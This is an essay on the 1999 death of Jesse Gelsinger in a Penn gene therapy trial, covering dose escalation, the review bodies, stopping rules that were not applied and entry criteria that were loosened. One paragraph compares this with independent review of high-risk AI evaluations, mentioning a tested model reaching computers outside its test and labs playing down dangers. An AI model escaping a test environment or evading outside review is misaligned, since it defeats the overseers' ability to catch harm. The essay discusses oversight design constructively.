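# The Gelsinger gene therapy death and independent review of high-risk AI tests

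## The trial, the death and the bodies that reviewed it

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died on September 17, 1999, while taking part in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). In gene therapy, doctors try to treat a disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a gene. Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*, calls his death the first that investigators traced directly to gene therapy. The death led to federal investigations, a lawsuit and lasting changes in how American universities and regulators supervise research on people.

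Two hospital ethics boards had approved the trial before it began, as had an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. A university committee had also examined the business interests of James Wilson, who directed the Penn institute behind the trial. None of these bodies treated the patients or ran the laboratory, and most of what they knew about the trial came from the people conducting it.

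### The disease and the vector

When the body breaks down protein, it produces ammonia, which is poisonous to the brain. Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme, helps convert the ammonia into urea, which leaves the body in urine. In people with OTC deficiency, a faulty gene makes the enzyme weak or absent, so ammonia builds up in the blood. The condition affects between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 80,000 people. Boys tend to have the severe form because the gene is on the X chromosome and they have only one copy of it.

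A boy with no working enzyme seems healthy at birth but falls into a coma within one to three days. Mark Batshaw, a pediatrician who helped lead the trial, said at a public meeting after Gelsinger's death that only half of these infants live through the first month, and that without a liver transplant only half of the survivors reach the age of five (NIH, *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting*, 1999). People with a partial deficiency can often manage on a low-protein diet and drugs that remove ammonia from the body by another route. Batshaw still put the death rate in the late-onset form at about 10 percent.

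A liver transplant supplies the missing enzyme but requires major surgery and lifelong drugs to suppress the immune system. The success of transplants also made the disease attractive to gene therapists. As Wilson (2009) explained in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, the liver is generally normal apart from the one faulty gene, so a working copy of that gene might do the job of a new organ.

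The Penn team needed a vector, a disabled virus that would carry the gene into liver cells. They used an adenovirus, from a family of viruses that cause colds and other infections. *Fatal systemic inflammatory response syndrome in a ornithine transcarbamylase deficient patient* (Raper, Chirmule and colleagues, 2003) describes how the team deleted two regions of the virus's genome, E1 and E4, and inserted the human OTC gene. Without the deleted regions the virus cannot multiply, but it can still enter a cell and deliver the gene, which the cell then uses to make the enzyme.

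Two drawbacks of adenoviral vectors limited how much a volunteer could hope to benefit. The new gene does not join the cell's chromosomes, and its effect wears off. In mice with OTC deficiency, an early version of the vector corrected the metabolic fault for several weeks to a month. The immune system also recognizes the virus's protein shell, whatever genes are inside, and produces antibodies that make a second dose ineffective. Volunteers who received the vector in a safety trial might therefore be unable to benefit from it later as a treatment, a risk the consent form listed.

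### How the trial raised the dose

The Penn study was a Phase I trial, a first test in people meant to find a safe dose rather than to treat. Animal experiments only roughly predict the dose at which harm begins in humans, so investigators start far below the dose that hurt the animals. They give this low dose to a small group, called a cohort, and observe the effects before giving the next cohort a higher dose. They record every adverse event, meaning any harm or abnormal result after dosing, whether or not the treatment caused it.

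The trial graded these events by severity, and Grade III meant severe. A subject could have a severe laboratory reading without feeling ill. Even so, the protocol (the trial's written plan) contained a stopping rule that required the investigators to halt the trial if even one subject had a single Grade III toxicity.

The dose rose in six "half-log" steps, each multiplying it by about 3.2 (the square root of ten). Two steps therefore raised it tenfold. The team measured doses in virus particles per kilogram of body weight and rounded the numbers.

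| Cohort | Particles per kilogram | Multiple of first dose | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×10⁹ | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6×10⁹ | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2×10¹⁰ | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 6×10¹⁰ | 30 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×10¹¹ | 100 | 3 |
| 6 | 6×10¹¹ | 300 | 2 |

An FDA reviewer told the NIH meeting that the first dose was 500 times lower than one that had produced no effect in monkeys and other primates. The last dose was 17 times lower than the one at which an earlier version of the vector caused severe liver damage and a clotting disorder in macaques. The plan called for three subjects in each cohort. The fourth cohort had an extra subject because the FDA asked for one after a severe liver reading, and Gelsinger was the last subject in the sixth.

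The first subject received the vector on April 7, 1997, and the trial took almost two and a half years to reach the eighteenth. This was partly because the protocol required waiting periods between subjects and between cohorts, though Wilson also blamed the difficulty of finding eligible volunteers with such a rare disease. The investigators could have ended the trial at a lower dose if the vector had clearly corrected the subjects' metabolism without toxicity. But only three of the eleven subjects with symptoms showed a partial correction, which was not statistically significant, and the team went on to the highest dose.

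Raising a dose in this way protects people best when harm increases gradually, because researchers can then take a mild reaction in one cohort as a warning of a worse one in the next. Harm from adenovirus may not increase gradually. At the December 1999 meeting, Wilson described its toxicity as "elbow-shaped", with problems appearing slowly as the dose rises, followed by an extreme reaction. He suggested that future trials raise the dose in smaller steps.

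### Gelsinger's part in it

Gelsinger had a mild form of the disease, with the defective gene in only some of his cells. Doctors diagnosed him at age two, and he kept his ammonia down with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day, according to *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), a history of the case in the magazine Distillations. At 17 he stopped taking the drugs regularly. In December 1998 his ammonia rose so high that he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator, but he recovered without apparent damage, and by 1999 his doctors considered the disease generally under control.

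Jesse Gelsinger had heard about the Penn trial from his physician. He took unpaid leave from his job to join, though the trial didn't pay him and wasn't expected to benefit him medically. The investigators hoped their results would lead to a treatment for newborns. Jesse's father, Paul, remembered him saying that the worst that could happen was that he would die and perhaps help doctors find a way to save sick babies.

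On September 13, 1999, doctors ran a catheter from Gelsinger's groin to the right hepatic artery, which feeds the liver, and over two hours infused about an ounce of fluid containing 38 trillion virus particles. He was the second subject to receive the top dose and the eighteenth and last in the trial. The team coded him as 019 rather than 018 because a volunteer who dropped out as patient 001 later returned as patient 015.

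The other subject at the top dose, a 19-year-old woman, had a fever, flu-like symptoms and some passing laboratory abnormalities, similar to the reactions in earlier cohorts. About 18 hours after Gelsinger's infusion, his mental state changed and he developed jaundice. Raper and colleagues reported that none of the first 17 subjects had shown either sign. By the second evening he was essentially comatose. His doctors tried dialysis and a ventilator. His liver tests briefly improved on the third day, then worsened. Inflammation spread through his body, and his lungs and other organs failed. A neurological examination on the fifth day found that he was unlikely to recover any meaningful brain function, and the doctors withdrew life support.

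Gelsinger died 98 hours after receiving the vector. The autopsy and later studies pointed to an uncontrolled immune reaction to it, but nine years later Wilson still could not explain why Gelsinger had reacted so differently from the woman who received the same dose.

### Who ran the trial

Wilson was the trial's sponsor, the person legally responsible to the FDA for it. He directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, where about 250 people worked, and he supplied the expertise in vectors and animal studies. Steven Raper, a surgeon at Penn, was the principal investigator named in the application to the Penn ethics board and the physician responsible for the subjects while they were in the hospital. Batshaw, who by then worked at Children's National Medical Center in Washington, had helped invent the standard drug treatment for OTC deficiency. He was the principal investigator named in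 the application to the second ethics board, at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and on the NIH grant that supported the work.

Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries, and he said the three men split the tasks this way partly to manage conflicts of interest. But the FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), a letter setting out its case against Wilson, pointed out that he had also signed the federal form that made him an investigator, and that he attended meetings where the team discussed prospective subjects and changes to the protocol. A sponsor ordinarily monitors the investigators, so Wilson's dual role as sponsor and investigator removed a check before any outside reviewer was involved.

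### What each reviewer received and could stop

An institutional review board (IRB) is an ethics committee, usually inside a hospital or university, that approves research on people before it starts and re-approves it at intervals. The two boards in this trial based their decisions on the protocol, the consent form and the investigators' own reports on progress and adverse events. Either board could stop the research at its own institution by refusing or withdrawing approval.

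The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which the NIH set up in 1974, reviewed gene therapy protocols in public. Its members read each applicant's protocol, consent form and animal results. The RAC approved the Penn trial in December 1995 over some members' objections, when the trial still needed its approval to start. By the time Gelsinger died, the RAC was an advisory body and could not itself order anyone to stop dosing.

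The FDA received much more. Before testing an unlicensed drug on people, a sponsor must send the agency an application containing animal data, manufacturing details and the full protocol. The sponsor must then report changes and adverse events during the trial. The agency can impose a clinical hold, which forbids further dosing, and can send inspectors to read the records. Little of this happens in public. After the death, the FDA's commissioner had to make a special decision, in the memo *Disclosure of Information* (1999), to release even summary data from the Penn trial.

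Penn's Conflict of Interest Standing Committee reviewed Wilson's holdings and roles in Genovo and could recommend ways to manage the financial conflict, such as limiting his part in running the company. Its remit did not cover doses or test results, and it had no say over whether the trial continued.

Most of this was paper review, meaning review based on documents written by the people under review. Wilson counted 86 communications with the FDA before the trial went on hold, and an FDA official told the RAC that the agency seldom asks for such close contact. But frequent contact helps a reviewer only as far as the reports are accurate and complete. In 2002, the FDA wrote to Wilson about a progress report he had corrected a year late. It objected that Penn's IRB had been "forced to depend on the misleading submission" while deciding whether the dose should keep rising.

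A reviewer can avoid this dependence if it has record access, the right to read the raw data and logs as well as the summaries. To act on what it finds, it also needs stop authority, the power to halt the work without the consent of those running it. The FDA had both, but its inspection of the institute's records began more than ten weeks after Gelsinger died. The inspection ran from November 30, 1999, to January 19, 2000, according to the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000). The two IRBs had stop authority but relied on what the investigators sent them.

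Laboratories that build advanced AI models now face a similar problem of review. Some of their tests are dangerous in themselves. A high-risk AI evaluation might have a model try to break into computers, and a set-up error could let it reach computers outside the test. Laboratories also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Each laboratory decides largely for itself whether to run a test or release a model, usually under a safety framework, its own published rules on which model abilities require which safeguards. It may bring in an outside evaluator, a body it does not own, to test its models or review its safety work. The Penn trial had outside reviewers too, so the question for AI is what an evaluator would need to see, and what it would need the power to halt, to catch a danger that the laboratory had missed or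 played down.

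## What the reviewers weighed before the first dose

The RAC debated the Penn trial in public at its meeting of December 4 and 5, 1995, sixteen months before the first subject received the vector. Full reviews were becoming rare. Since September the committee had left 11 protocols to the FDA alone, and only three protocols were on the December agenda. The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (1995) records two recurring concerns about the Penn protocol. The team wanted to give a potentially toxic virus to people who were mostly well, and to deliver it through a catheter in the hepatic artery.

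### The committee's debate

Robert Erickson of the University of Arizona, the first of three members assigned to review the protocol, began with objections. Most of the proposed subjects managed well on diet and drugs, and some had never had a symptom. The new gene would stop working after a couple of months, so the subjects could expect no lasting benefit. The vector might also inflame the liver, the one organ that could make up for the missing enzyme, and cause an ammonia crisis. In baboons, liver enzymes had leaked into the blood in two waves, with a 12-fold rise in the second. Erickson said he would find the trial more acceptable if doctors could give the vector repeatedly through a vein, to children whose disease threatened their lives.

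Rochelle Hirschhorn of New York University accepted men with a partial deficiency and women with symptoms as subjects, but she objected to including women who carried the faulty gene without symptoms, about 80 percent of whom would never have any. She also had doubts about the vector. The version under review, the team's second generation, lacked the E1 region and had a mutation that disabled another gene, E2A, at 39°C. Body temperature is 37°C, so E2A might still partly work. Hirschhorn suggested more animal studies with better vectors first, because anyone who received this one might become immune to later ones.

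The third reviewer, Kathleen McGraw, asked for one man and two women at each dose, in case the sexes reacted differently. She also warned the team not to oversell the study when recruiting through a patients' organization.

Wilson told the committee that a monkey given the maximum dose of the first-generation vector had died within two days, and that the second-generation vector did less damage to the liver. Stephen Straus, an NIH scientist on the committee, asked whether monkeys were a fair test, because human adenoviruses multiply poorly in their cells. Wilson had no primate data on this point. Straus also asked whether a past adenovirus infection might make the liver injury worse. Wilson replied that animals with prior immunity had shown less toxicity. In 2009, Wilson still listed immune memory among the possible explanations for Gelsinger's reaction, since Gelsinger had more antibody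 against the virus than the woman who received the same dose. However, later animal studies had not reproduced so large an effect.

Some members came to support the trial. Therese Lysaught, of the University of Dayton, thought relatively healthy adults could consent freely because they were not under pressure from illness. Hirschhorn answered that having a sick child puts more pressure on a mother than being ill herself. Straus remained unhappy about risking liver injury in people who were fairly well. But Erickson said the answers had allayed most of his concerns, and he moved for approval. The motion passed 12 to 1, with 4 abstentions.

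The approval carried five conditions, which the three reviewers had to check:

- The team would infuse the vector into a vein instead of the hepatic artery.
- It would use a metabolic test to decide which women without symptoms could enter.
- It would isolate subjects until they stopped shedding virus.
- It would exclude anyone infected with hepatitis B or C.
- It would revise the consent form, including its account of the risks of the new route.

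None of these limited the dose, and none kept out men with mild disease, the group to which Gelsinger belonged.

### How the route changed back

The team had chosen the hepatic artery to confine the vector to one lobe of the liver. Erickson preferred a vein because subjects would not need the arterial catheter. He didn't think the change would protect their livers, since much of the virus would pass through the liver into the general circulation by either route. Wilson said his primate studies had found no difference in toxicity between the two routes, and he accepted the change.

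The FDA then asked for studies of where the vector went after injection into a vein. Anne Pilaro, an FDA toxicologist, told the NIH meeting in December 1999 that in mice the vector spread widely and reached the ovaries, where it persisted for 90 days. This raised the possibility that a subject might pass the new gene to her children. The RAC's policy at the time treated any vector in the reproductive organs as an "absolute stop", so the FDA put the application on hold. The team then infused its third-generation vector, which lacked E1 and E4, into baboons through the hepatic artery and found no vector in their reproductive organs. The FDA judged the artery the safer route and cleared the trial on October 21, 1996, by Wilson's account.

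This decision was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weak. The baboons differed from the mice in species as well as in route of delivery, so the comparison couldn't show that using the artery had kept the vector contained. Gelsinger's autopsy found that the vector had spread to his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow.

The RAC had required infusion through a vein to avoid one hazard, and the FDA reversed that condition to avoid another, partly in deference to the RAC's own rule. Nobody told the RAC, so its members couldn't weigh the two hazards together. In December 1999, Batshaw apologized to the committee for not having returned to it before using the artery, and Wilson called the omission an oversight. It's unclear whether keeping to a vein would have helped Gelsinger. Pilaro said the toxic threshold appeared in animals whatever the route. But an NIH report quoted by Steinbrook suggested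 that the high dose, infused directly into the liver, had quickly saturated the receptors there and spilled into the rest of the body.

The vector had changed too. Most of the animal studies in the RAC application concerned the second-generation vector, so the first subject received a different vector by a different route from the ones that twelve members had voted for.

### The end of the committee's vote

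At the same 1995 meeting, the RAC learned that Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, was considering whether to end its power to approve individual trials, which it had just used. The law already required the FDA to review every trial, and Varmus worried that people took NIH approval as a judgment of the quality of the science. The members voted 16 to 0 to keep their power over novel protocols. Straus wanted a public forum "which has some teeth in it", and Erickson said he would resign if the committee could no longer approve or reject protocols.

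The RAC didn't meet again for a year, during which the FDA reviewed and cleared the Penn trial. When the committee reconvened on December 9, 1996, Varmus presented a plan for it to discuss novel trials in public but no longer approve them. The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (1996) record that several members feared losing track of protocols once they reached the FDA. Robertson Parkman, of Childrens Hospital of Los Angeles, wanted investigators to report how closely the final version followed the committee's recommendations. Straus also wanted them to report every later amendment, because the FDA's reviews weren't public. Philip Noguchi, the FDA's representative, answered that the agency would send the RAC a summary of what it had done with the committee's advice.

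The Penn trial was already an example of what they feared. The FDA had cleared it seven weeks earlier, and the RAC did not know that its condition on the route of administration had been dropped. The members still had their vote when this happened, so the vote alone did not protect against such changes. They also needed the right to see the final protocol and to reopen their decision if it no longer matched what they had approved.

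The NIH went ahead with the plan, and the committee's role shrank further in later decades. Finch and Gostin (2026) recount in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* that the NIH narrowed the RAC's protocol reviews in 2016 and ended them in 2019. A successor panel on new biotechnologies held its last meeting in September 2025.

### Adults or newborns

The investigators first planned to test the vector in dying newborns, according to Steinbrook, but changed their minds after taking advice. Arthur Caplan, a prominent bioethicist at Penn and a member of Wilson's department, favored testing it in adults. So did a panel that the investigators convened with the National Urea Cycle Disorders Foundation, a group of affected families. Batshaw said the panel's decision was unanimous.

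One argument for enrolling adults instead of newborns was that adults could consent more freely. The parents of a newborn in a coma would have to decide within hours or days, while their child was at risk of death or brain damage, and Wilson considered that situation coercive. An adult whose disease was under control could take weeks to decide and could refuse without losing anything.

Harm from the vector would also be easier to recognize in adults. Before the formal application, the FDA had asked whether severely affected infant boys might be better subjects. The team replied that it would struggle to tell a death caused by the vector from one caused by the disease. Batshaw's survival figures support this. If half of affected newborns die in their first month, a cohort of three has a seven-in-eight chance of at least one death even without the vector. A rule that stopped the trial after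 one severe event would then halt it almost at once, for reasons unrelated to the vector. If the investigators discounted such deaths, they might miss a lethal dose.

The argument for enrolling newborns was that they had the most to gain and the least to lose. In 1995 Wilson told the RAC that the vector might suit patients close to a crisis, since it could produce useful amounts of the enzyme within 24 hours. A few weeks of enzyme might get an infant through the first coma but would do little for an adult already stable on drugs. But infants would benefit only from doses high enough to work. A dose-escalation trial starts with doses chosen for their safety, and the Penn team found no significant correction in adults even at the highest doses. The first infants would probably have faced the risk without benefiting, and might have become immune to the vector.

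At the 1999 meeting, Arthur Beaudet, a geneticist at Baylor College of Medicine, proposed a middle course of testing the treatment in infant boys who had survived the first crisis and were in stable condition, waiting for a liver transplant. They stood to benefit, and harm from the vector would be easier to see in them than in a newborn in a coma. Beaudet wanted strong animal evidence first that the treatment was safe and likely to work. Parents would still have to consent for their sons, but they would have more time to think. Wilson, too, later questioned the choice of adults, but he noted that sicker and younger subjects raised ethical problems of their own.

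### The safety margin

Whichever group the team chose, the risk depended on how far the highest human dose was below a dangerous one. The investigators could estimate that margin only from animal studies. The doses below come from Wilson's and the FDA's presentations to the NIH in 1999.

| Dose, particles per kilogram | What happened at that dose | Multiple of the planned human maximum |
|---|---|---|
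| 1×10¹³ | Rhesus monkeys developed liver failure and a clotting disorder, and some died | 17 |
| 5×10¹² | Highest dose that rhesus monkeys tolerated, given through the vein that feeds the liver | 8 |
| 2×10¹² | Highest dose without severe harm in baboons | 3 |
| 6×10¹¹ | Planned maximum for people | 1 |

The team's 17-fold gap is the first row divided by the last: 10¹³ ÷ (6×10¹¹) ≈ 16.7. It measures the distance to a lethal dose, while the distance to a dose the monkeys tolerated was about half that. (The 1999 minutes call the latter gap "eightyfold", but the two doses they give differ by a factor of about eight.)

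Wilson wrote that the team believed its true safety margin was 100- to 1,000-fold. The monkeys that set the 17-fold figure had received the first-generation vector, and the trial's third-generation vector was much less toxic in mice. For the team's estimate to hold, the new vector had to be about 6 to 60 times safer than the old one. The team also gave the new vector to baboons in a rehearsal of the trial and saw only minor, passing abnormalities. Wilson described that study as covering both the starting and the final human doses. But Pilaro said the most the team could get into a baboon through the hepatic artery was half the highest human dose.

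The assumed improvement had a weakness that was partly visible in 1995. Wilson had explained to the RAC that the liver injury came in two phases, the first caused by the virus particles themselves and the second by immune cells attacking the infected liver. Removing more of the virus's genes could be expected to lessen the second phase, because infected cells would make fewer viral proteins, but it left the protein shell unchanged. By 2009 Wilson's leading hypothesis was that proteins in the shell had set off the reaction that killed Gelsinger, and that changes to the genes inside had not prevented it. The new vector may therefore have been almost as likely as the old one to cause that reaction. It was probably safer in other ways, since monkeys in a 1998 study survived it at the dose that had killed others.

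Toxicity also rose steeply with dose. Pilaro said that in monkeys and mice, the lethal dose was only two to five times the highest tolerated dose. A single 3.2-fold step in the human trial could in principle go from a tolerated dose to a lethal one. A 17-fold gap amounts to fewer than three such steps, which is a small margin when the first people to receive the vector may be more sensitive than monkeys.

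The animal data also had defects, which became known only after the death. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA* reported on a letter the agency sent to Wilson in July 2000. The FDA said that in one monkey toxicity study, the institute had used vector that was more than two years old and past its expiry date. Weakened vector could have led the team to underestimate toxicity in the animal studies it used to set the human dose. If the vector had lost half its strength, for example, the dose the monkeys appeared to tolerate was only half the recorded one, and the true safety margin would also be half what the team calculated. The FDA also said the institute's pathology report understated the liver damage in two of the monkeys. The agency could not reconstruct three of the institute's animal studies from the surviving records, some of which sat on open shelves in an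 unused restroom.

The RAC could not have found any of this in 1995, because its members had to take the strength of the vector and the reading of the liver slides on trust. A reviewer who could check the expiry dates of the vector used in each study and send the slides to a second pathologist would have had a fair chance of catching both problems before the first dose.

### Savulescu's criticism

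Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued after the death that the ethics review had failed at its first task, which was to decide whether the expected harm to subjects was reasonable before asking whether they consented. Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how much worse off it would leave the person. He thought the committees had let the adults' ability to consent outweigh the fact that adults had more to lose.

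Savulescu illustrated this in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. If Gelsinger had 50 years ahead of him at a quality of 0.8, or 40 quality-adjusted years, a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would give him an expected loss of 0.004 of a year, about a day and a half. A newborn who was going to die anyway would lose nothing. Savulescu thought it irrational to choose even a small expected loss over none, even though Gelsinger was willing to volunteer.

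The comparison understates what a newborn had to lose. By Batshaw's figures, about a quarter of affected newborns reach the age of five even without a transplant. If a newborn has a one-in-four chance of living 50 years at a quality of 0.4, to allow for the disabilities common among survivors, the expected total is 5 quality-adjusted years, an eighth of Gelsinger's 40. Savulescu's ranking would still hold unless the vector was more than eight times as dangerous to a sick newborn as to a stable adult.

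But the ranking covers only the harm to each subject, and the team's best defense concerned the trial as a whole. If deaths from the disease hid deaths from the vector, the investigators might expose many more infants before they recognized a lethal dose. A trial with less expected harm per subject could then do more harm overall. Steinbrook concluded that either choice of subjects can be justified or criticized, which seems right if that choice is considered by itself.

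The RAC did not rely on consent alone. Its members spent much of the debate on liver injury, and Erickson, Hirschhorn and Straus all argued that some or all of the subjects were too healthy to justify the risk. Savulescu also blamed an ethics committee for steering the team toward adults, but that advice came largely from families and from Caplan, a colleague of Wilson's. The criticism does hold for how the RAC acted on its doubts. The RAC changed the route of administration and screened out some women without symptoms, but it approved the plan to raise the dose in healthy adults without setting a dose limit of its own.

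Whether that was reasonable depends on the probability of serious harm, and neither Savulescu nor the reviewers had a good figure for it. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, many people would accept a willing adult's participation as a gift. At 1 in 100, Savulescu's method gives an expected loss of nearly five months of healthy life, for a study that offered the subject no medical benefit. The lower risk seemed plausible if the margin was up to 1,000-fold, as the team believed, but not if it was 17-fold or less on a steep curve. The reviewers could approve the design as defensible if they assumed the larger margin, but they had no independent way to test that assumption because the animal evidence for it came from Wilson's institute.

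## The stopping rules and entry criteria that were not applied

The protocol's stopping rule and its entry criteria, which excluded people at greater risk, were meant to protect the subjects if the safety margin was smaller than the team believed. But the investigators graded the reactions and checked the criteria themselves, and an outside reviewer would not ordinarily learn of a lapse unless the investigators reported it. After inspecting the records, the FDA concluded that the team had continued dosing when the rule required a halt, and that Gelsinger had not met the entry criteria when he received the vector.

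### What the stopping rule required

Section 4.3 of the protocol, which the FDA quoted in its November 2000 letter to Wilson, set the stopping rules. If two subjects had Grade II toxicity, which the protocol classed as mild, the trial would go on hold until the investigators, both IRBs and the FDA had accepted an explanation. If "a single patient develops Grade III or higher toxicity", the trial would "also be halted."

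The wording did not specify how a halt after a Grade III toxicity would end. Thomas Eggerman, an FDA medical officer, described the rule at the NIH meeting in December 1999 as if both triggers worked the same way, putting the trial on hold until outside reviewers accepted an explanation. On that reading, the trial could resume after a severe reaction, but the investigators could not make that decision alone.

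This was stricter than the ordinary federal reporting rules. Jay Siegel, another FDA official, explained at the same meeting that "severe" refers to the grade of a reaction, while "serious" refers to its consequences for the patient, such as a longer hospital stay. The regulations require an urgent report only for serious events, so the team had to follow its own protocol on when to stop and call the agency.

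### The first three cohorts

The milder trigger seems to have applied long before anyone had a severe reaction. The FDA found Grade II toxicities in more than one subject in the second cohort, at a hundredth of Gelsinger's dose, and again in the third. It faulted the team for not notifying the IRBs, which therefore had no explanation to accept or reject. The team discussed the results with the FDA before each dose increase that followed, and the agency agreed to the increases, but it was the only one of the three outside bodies named in section 4.3 to do so.

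The FDA gave some of its instructions by telephone, and the team did not always follow them. In a call on February 23, 1998, the agency told the institute to wait at least 30 days between subjects, to see whether any anemia cleared up. The instruction appears in notes from a team meeting that Wilson attended two days later. The team dosed the next subject on March 9, 14 days after the previous infusion.

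In the same call, the institute proposed to stop using antibody levels as an entry criterion, and the FDA refused. About two weeks after the refusal, the team dosed a subject whose antibody reading was 1280, although the protocol required a reading below 1280. This may have been the March 9 infusion. A reading exactly at the limit probably made little medical difference, but Wilson later conceded that the words "less than" were clear.

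### Four severe readings in the fourth cohort

The fourth cohort received 6×10¹⁰ particles per kilogram, a tenth of Gelsinger's dose. On June 25, 1998, one subject had a Grade III rise in transaminases, enzymes that leak into the blood from injured liver cells. One enzyme reached 5.5 times the upper limit of normal and another 7.9 times. The FDA later counted Grade III rises in all four subjects.

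| Subject in cohort 4 | Grade III liver enzyme rise | Did the FDA agree before the next infusion? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | Yes |
| Third, coded 013 | Yes, 5.3 times the upper limit | No |
| Fourth, coded 014 | Yes, five to six times the upper limit | No |

The investigators reported the first two cases to the FDA, which each time allowed them to enroll another subject. They had offered an explanation based on the subjects' medical histories. In January 1999 Wilson told the FDA that he intended to exclude people with a history of intravenous drug administration or long-term treatment with Dilantin or Lamictal, two epilepsy drugs. In these two cases the FDA at least decided that the trial could continue, although section 4.3 also called for a halt that the IRBs would know about.

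The team did not make the changes it had promised. The FDA included the failure to add them to the protocol among its charges in a warning letter to Wilson in March 2000 (Seachrist 2000). Steinbrook noted that tighter exclusions would have kept out more people whose medical histories put them at risk of liver toxicity.

Unlike in the earlier cases, the team didn't contact the FDA after subject 013's liver reading. It dosed subject 014, who had a similar reaction, and then started the fifth cohort, at more than three times the dose, without discussing the results with the agency. Raper admitted at the NIH meeting that the team should have called the FDA between subjects 013 and 014. He said it had sent the agency a written summary with a request to move to the next dose, and should have followed up by phone.

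The team had agreed to phone the FDA before each new cohort, and it promised volunteers in the consent form that it would discuss each group's results with the agency before raising the dose. The FDA concluded that this promise had misled prospective subjects for the fifth cohort about the agency's part in the decision.

One of the two subjects also had anemia that a routine test should have caught before the infusion, but the team did not properly label the blood sample and so never analyzed it. Tests on the day of the infusion showed Grade II anemia, which the FDA said should have delayed it. The anemia then worsened to Grade III, and the subject's blood abnormalities persisted until day 150. The FDA blacked out the subjects' codes, but its list of stopping-rule breaches includes only one person with both severe anemia and a severe liver reading.

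In the *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*, published in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, the institute accepted that it did not submit data due in October and November 1998 until January 1999. It added that the FDA then had the reports for more than six months before approving the sixth cohort in August 1999.

It is fair to criticize the FDA for letting the dose rise to ten times the fourth cohort's level. The agency had evidence of severe liver readings throughout that cohort and of a halt the team had missed. But its approval in August could not make up for the decisions that were not made in 1998. Section 4.3 required a halt before the next infusion because a later report cannot protect someone who has already received the vector.

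The liver readings were not a clear sign that a higher dose would kill someone. The enzyme rises were temporary, and Raper said that liver biopsies in the trial generally showed minimal to mild inflammation. He also said that only low platelets and low phosphate seemed to increase with the dose. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999) described the two subjects as having become "very sick", which seems too strong.

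They still needed an explanation, and the team had none for subjects 013 and 014. Medical history may explain one or two abnormal results, but it is a weaker explanation when everyone at the same dose reacts the same way. The FDA thought the dose might be responsible. A reviewer who received results directly from the hospital laboratory could have seen the pattern in the autumn of 1998, without waiting for the team's summary.

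### Five breaches or two

In its 2000 letter, the FDA listed five subjects whose unexplained Grade III toxicities should have stopped the trial. Two were the subjects in the fourth cohort whose liver enzymes had risen. The other three had high fevers, and two of these also had low blood phosphate. One of those two was almost certainly the 19-year-old woman who was first in the sixth cohort, since Eggerman had told the NIH meeting that she had Grade III fever and low phosphate. Gelsinger was the next person to receive the vector, so by the FDA's count, the protocol required a halt immediately before his infusion.

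The FDA's February 2002 letter, written after Wilson had replied to the charges, lists only the two liver cases as breaches of the stopping rule. The agency now relied on toxicities that the protocol had "expressly identified as stopping criteria" in a table. It did not explain why it had dropped the other three cases, but the table may not have covered fever or phosphate levels. The letter also omits the charge about the 30-day wait.

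The narrower list is easier to defend, because most subjects had some fever and a brief fever is weak evidence of liver damage. But the list may still be incomplete. Elsewhere in the 2002 letter, the FDA criticized Wilson for failing to tell the IRBs that one subject in the fifth cohort and one in the sixth had Grade III toxicities from the same table. The FDA did not explain why these events should have been reported to the IRBs under section 4.3 but did not count as missed halts.

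The investigators also changed the stopping rule during the trial. Version 4 of the protocol revised section 4.3 in July 1998, within weeks of the first severe liver reading, and again in November. The FDA disregarded both revisions because Wilson had never submitted them to the agency. An IRB had received version 4, so the trial's reviewers had different versions of the rule. The FDA's letters do not include the revised wording, and the timing alone does not prove that the team relaxed the rule to fit what had happened. But reviewers who rely on a stopping rule need to approve any change before it takes effect.

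Wilson later described the protocol as a "living document". Some revisions contained as many as 54 changes, and he acknowledged that the team had not properly documented and reported all of them to the FDA and the IRBs. This also confused the team's own members. He attributed much of the trouble to a lack of staff. Each research nurse oversaw up to three gene therapy protocols at once, and a quality assurance group of at most seven people covered up to seven active trials. Wilson accepted that he should not have gone ahead without enough people to follow the protocol.

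### How the entry criteria loosened

On August 11, 1997, after the first cohort, the team sent version 2 of the protocol to Penn's IRB. The cover letter told the board that the preface listed every modification. The preface did list dozens, including changes to the criteria for entering the trial, but it left out two that mattered for safety:

- The upper limit for ammonia in the blood rose from 50 to 70 micromoles per liter. A normal level is 15 to 35.
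- The team removed the exclusion for people with a "history of hepatic or vascular disease", meaning disease of the liver or blood vessels.

A careful reader could have found the new ammonia limit on page 19, but only someone who knew the old limit would have recognized the change. The missing exclusion was harder to spot because the new version did not mention it at all. The FDA had received the same incomplete list but refused to treat the deletion as part of the approved plan. When Eggerman described the trial's design in December 1999, he still listed a history of liver disease as a ground for exclusion.

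The deletion affected at least one subject, who had an inherited disorder in how the body handles bilirubin, a yellow pigment that the liver clears from the blood. The FDA said the original criterion would have excluded this person. An assistant with no knowledge of gene therapy would have found both changes by comparing the old and new protocols line by line, but the reviewers had a list of changes that the investigators described as complete.

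Every version of the protocol also included blood tests of cytotoxic T lymphocytes, immune cells that kill infected cells, but the team never carried them out. The FDA understood these tests as a way to identify volunteers with high existing immunity and to follow the immune response after the infusion. The institute had not finished developing the test when the trial stopped, or even by April 2000.

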